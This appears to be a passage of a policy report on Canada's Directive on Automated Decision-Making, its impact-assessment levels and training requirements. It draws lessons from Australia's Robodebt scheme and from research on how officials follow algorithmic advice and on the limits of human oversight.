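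Canada's directive puts training where mistakes matter most, but it is more specific about who needs training than about what they should be able to do afterwards. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that officials who understand a system's faults may still be unable to stop it.

### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive applies when a system makes or helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include recommending whether to approve a benefit, estimating the probability of fraud, and summarising a client's file for the officer who decides. The directive covers a system even if an officer always makes the final decision. It covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, and according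 to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) it may extend to AI agents.

About 97 institutions have to comply with the rule. It exempts the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays some benefits. It also exempts systems that only automate calculations or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. The latest amendments date from June 2025, and departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply with them (Etemad, 2026, *SCITUS*).

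### How a system gets its level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the questionnaire that each department uses to rate its own systems. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Another 41 questions cover consultation and safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for these lowers its risk score by 15%.

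The discount for safeguards can move a system to a lower level. Suppose a system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit scores 96 points, or 57%, which is Level III. If it earns at least 62 points for safeguards, its score falls to 81.6, or 48%, which is Level II. Good safeguards are a reason to worry less about a system, but under this rule they also reduce the training its reviewers need.

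Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, this makes a system look safer when its owners know less about it. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores like these can create risk if people make errors or misread them.

### What each level requires

After its third review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed training requirements as an issue for later reviews (*3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*), and it considered them in the fourth. The table compares the 2023 rules, from the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, with the draft in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The clause numbers in the version adopted in 2025 differ from those in the draft, so other details may have changed too.

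| Level | Training, 2023 rules | Training, 2024 draft | Human involvement, 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Training for each role on using and explaining the system, at a high level | The system may decide alone, but people check its quality and can override it |
| II | Documentation on the system | Same as Level I | Same as Level I |
| III | Documentation and completed courses | Recurring training for each role, including technical aspects of the system | People review the output for accuracy, and a person makes the final decision |
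| IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Same as Level III | Same as Level III |

At Level I or II, the draft would let the system refuse an application for the disability benefit without a caseworker seeing the file. At Level III, a trained caseworker would have to review the system's recommendation to refuse and make the decision. Level IV would require the same review, but the Treasury Board, rather than the department's most senior official, would have to approve the system before launch.

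The draft improves on the 2023 rules by requiring some training at every level. It also requires departments to record complaints and human overrides and use these records to find and fix problems, which is a first step toward monitoring across many cases. But override records alone would not include the wrong recommendations that caseworkers accept.

The draft is weaker on what the training should achieve. It requires training in how to "use, oversee, explain or maintain" a system, but the requirements for each level cover only using and explaining it. They don't include finding errors, deciding when to override, or handling cases without the system, and there is no test. The draft also drops the Level IV requirement to verify that staff have completed their training. That check covered only attendance, but a department could at least have used it to see who had missed the course.

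### Did the training take place?

Departments must publish their impact assessments, but these reveal little about training. One covers a system used for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The system identifies cases where recalculating a claim would change nothing, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it 30 points and Level I, which under the 2023 rules meant no compulsory training. The rating may be reasonable, but if the system wrongly marks a case as needing no change, staff may never look at it again. At higher levels, assessments list the training the directive requires but do not show whether anyone received it.

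Das and colleagues examined all 409 systems in the federal AI register, which the government first published in November 2025, and found that entries rarely specify how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures. The register has no field for training and includes many systems outside the directive, so these omissions don't show that staff were untrained. No published audit seems to show what the training contained or whether it worked.

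The 2024 draft would have a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would also publish a yearly summary of departments' reporting. The draft does not require either document to include how many reviewers had completed training or how they performed on a test.

### Robodebt: a fault that staff could see

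Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began in 2015 and covered payments going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. It used data matching and arithmetic rather than AI, so nobody needed technical training to understand what was wrong with it.

A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for the whole year. The scheme often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging makes them appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income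 above A$200, the scheme claims a debt of A$5,200 (13 × A$400), even though the person owes nothing.

Before Robodebt, officials usually investigated such a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for pay records. The scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

Many officials had reason to know that averaging was wrong. In November 2014, before the scheme began, the social services department received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the Royal Commission that later investigated found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw wrong debts in her daily work and took her concerns as far as the head of the human services department, which ran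 the scheme. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer there, testified that he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

Other lawyers helped to keep the scheme going. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, recounts that in September 2017 the social services department's legal team sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme continued until 2019, even though tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging and several oversight agencies held inquiries.

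Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, blamed haste, indifference to the law, and officials' eagerness to please ministers who wanted savings. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis.

### What training could have prevented

| Failure | Could training have helped? |
|---|---|
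| Some officials treated an average as proof of fortnightly income | Yes, one worked example would have exposed the error |
| Staff who recognised wrong debts could not stop the scheme | Very little, because they lacked authority |
| Legal advice did not reach people who needed it | Partly, by teaching lawyers where to take a warning that managers ignore |
| Departments did not act on tribunal decisions | Partly, by teaching managers to look for patterns in lost cases |
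| Officials hid the legal problem | No |

Training might therefore have produced more objections, but the departments were already ignoring the ones they received. An official who can recognise a wrong debt also needs the power to cancel it, and someone outside the programme needs the power to suspend the system.

Canada's directive would probably have covered Robodebt, because it applies to data matching that informs decisions about benefits. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as evidence of a debt, which replaced an official's judgement. A department should therefore have failed if it tried to avoid the rules by arguing that the division was just a calculation.

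The directive's most useful protection would have been its requirement to publish an outside review. From Level II upwards, a department must have outside experts review the system and publish the review, or a summary, before launch. A competent reviewer would have noticed the problem with averaging, and welfare lawyers could have used the published review to challenge the scheme before the first notice went out. A duty to consult lawyers would have helped less, since Australian officials had legal advice and went ahead anyway.

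If Robodebt had been rated Level III, a person would have had to make each final decision, but the value of that review would have depended on how long they had. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 notices a week. Reviewing them would have taken about 285 full-time staff at half an hour per notice (10,000 hours at 35 hours a week), or 19 at two minutes per notice, which is too short to check a year of someone's earnings. The Canadian draft sets no minimum time, so a department could claim to comply with either number of staff.

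### When officials follow an algorithm's advice

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied how people use algorithmic advice. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

| Experiment | Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
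|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, so removing the algorithm would not have removed the bias.

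The third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, training on real cases might have a similar effect. But civil servants may differ from other citizens in many ways, and the experiment can't show how long a scandal's effect lasts.

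The first column of answers shows that participants did not trust the algorithm more than a human expert, but they could have trusted both too much. A department could test its own staff for selective adherence by giving different caseworkers the same file and recommendation, changing only the applicant's name, and comparing their decisions.

Experiments like these leave out most of the pressures of office work. Poland used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, citing a lack of time and fear of their supervisors' reaction. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses the Polish system as an example of why staff might not override a system's result. A course on automation bias would have helped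 these clerks little unless their managers had also given them more time and accepted their overrides.

### Does human oversight make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared what they require of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that people generally can't judge an algorithm's advice well enough to provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure.

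Green argues that the promise of oversight still lets an agency defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and that this official may take the blame when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need approval before going ahead.

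One reply is that people often fail at oversight because their employers don't give them what they need to do it well. The law firm DLA Piper says a reviewer must have authority, competence, independence, time and information, and that human review has little value without them. The Polish clerks had formal authority but little time or independence. In the third Pakistani trial, trained doctors scored higher when they also saw signals of how reliable the AI's advice was, which suggests that better support can help. But no trial seems to have tested whether trained benefits officers with enough time catch more of a system's errors.

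European regulators have recently moved towards this reply. In guidance from July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In a case like Robodebt, that would mean looking at payslips. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is higher, much as Canada does, in a checklist published in May 2026 (EDPS, 2026). DLA Piper notes that the checklist also includes training based on realistic scenarios.

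These documents are guidance. They describe sensible conditions for oversight but don't show that reviewers will succeed when all those conditions are met. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, even if he is too pessimistic about what people can do. The EU AI Act doesn't require any test of overseers' performance either.

Canada could ask for this evidence without redesigning its directive. Before launching a Level III or IV system, a department could have its own caseworkers review a few hundred past cases, with a mix of right and wrong recommendations, in the time they would normally have. It could then include the results in the summary for the Secretariat. If caseworkers caught most errors with 20 minutes per case but few with five, the department would know how many staff it needed, and might find that the system no longer saved money.
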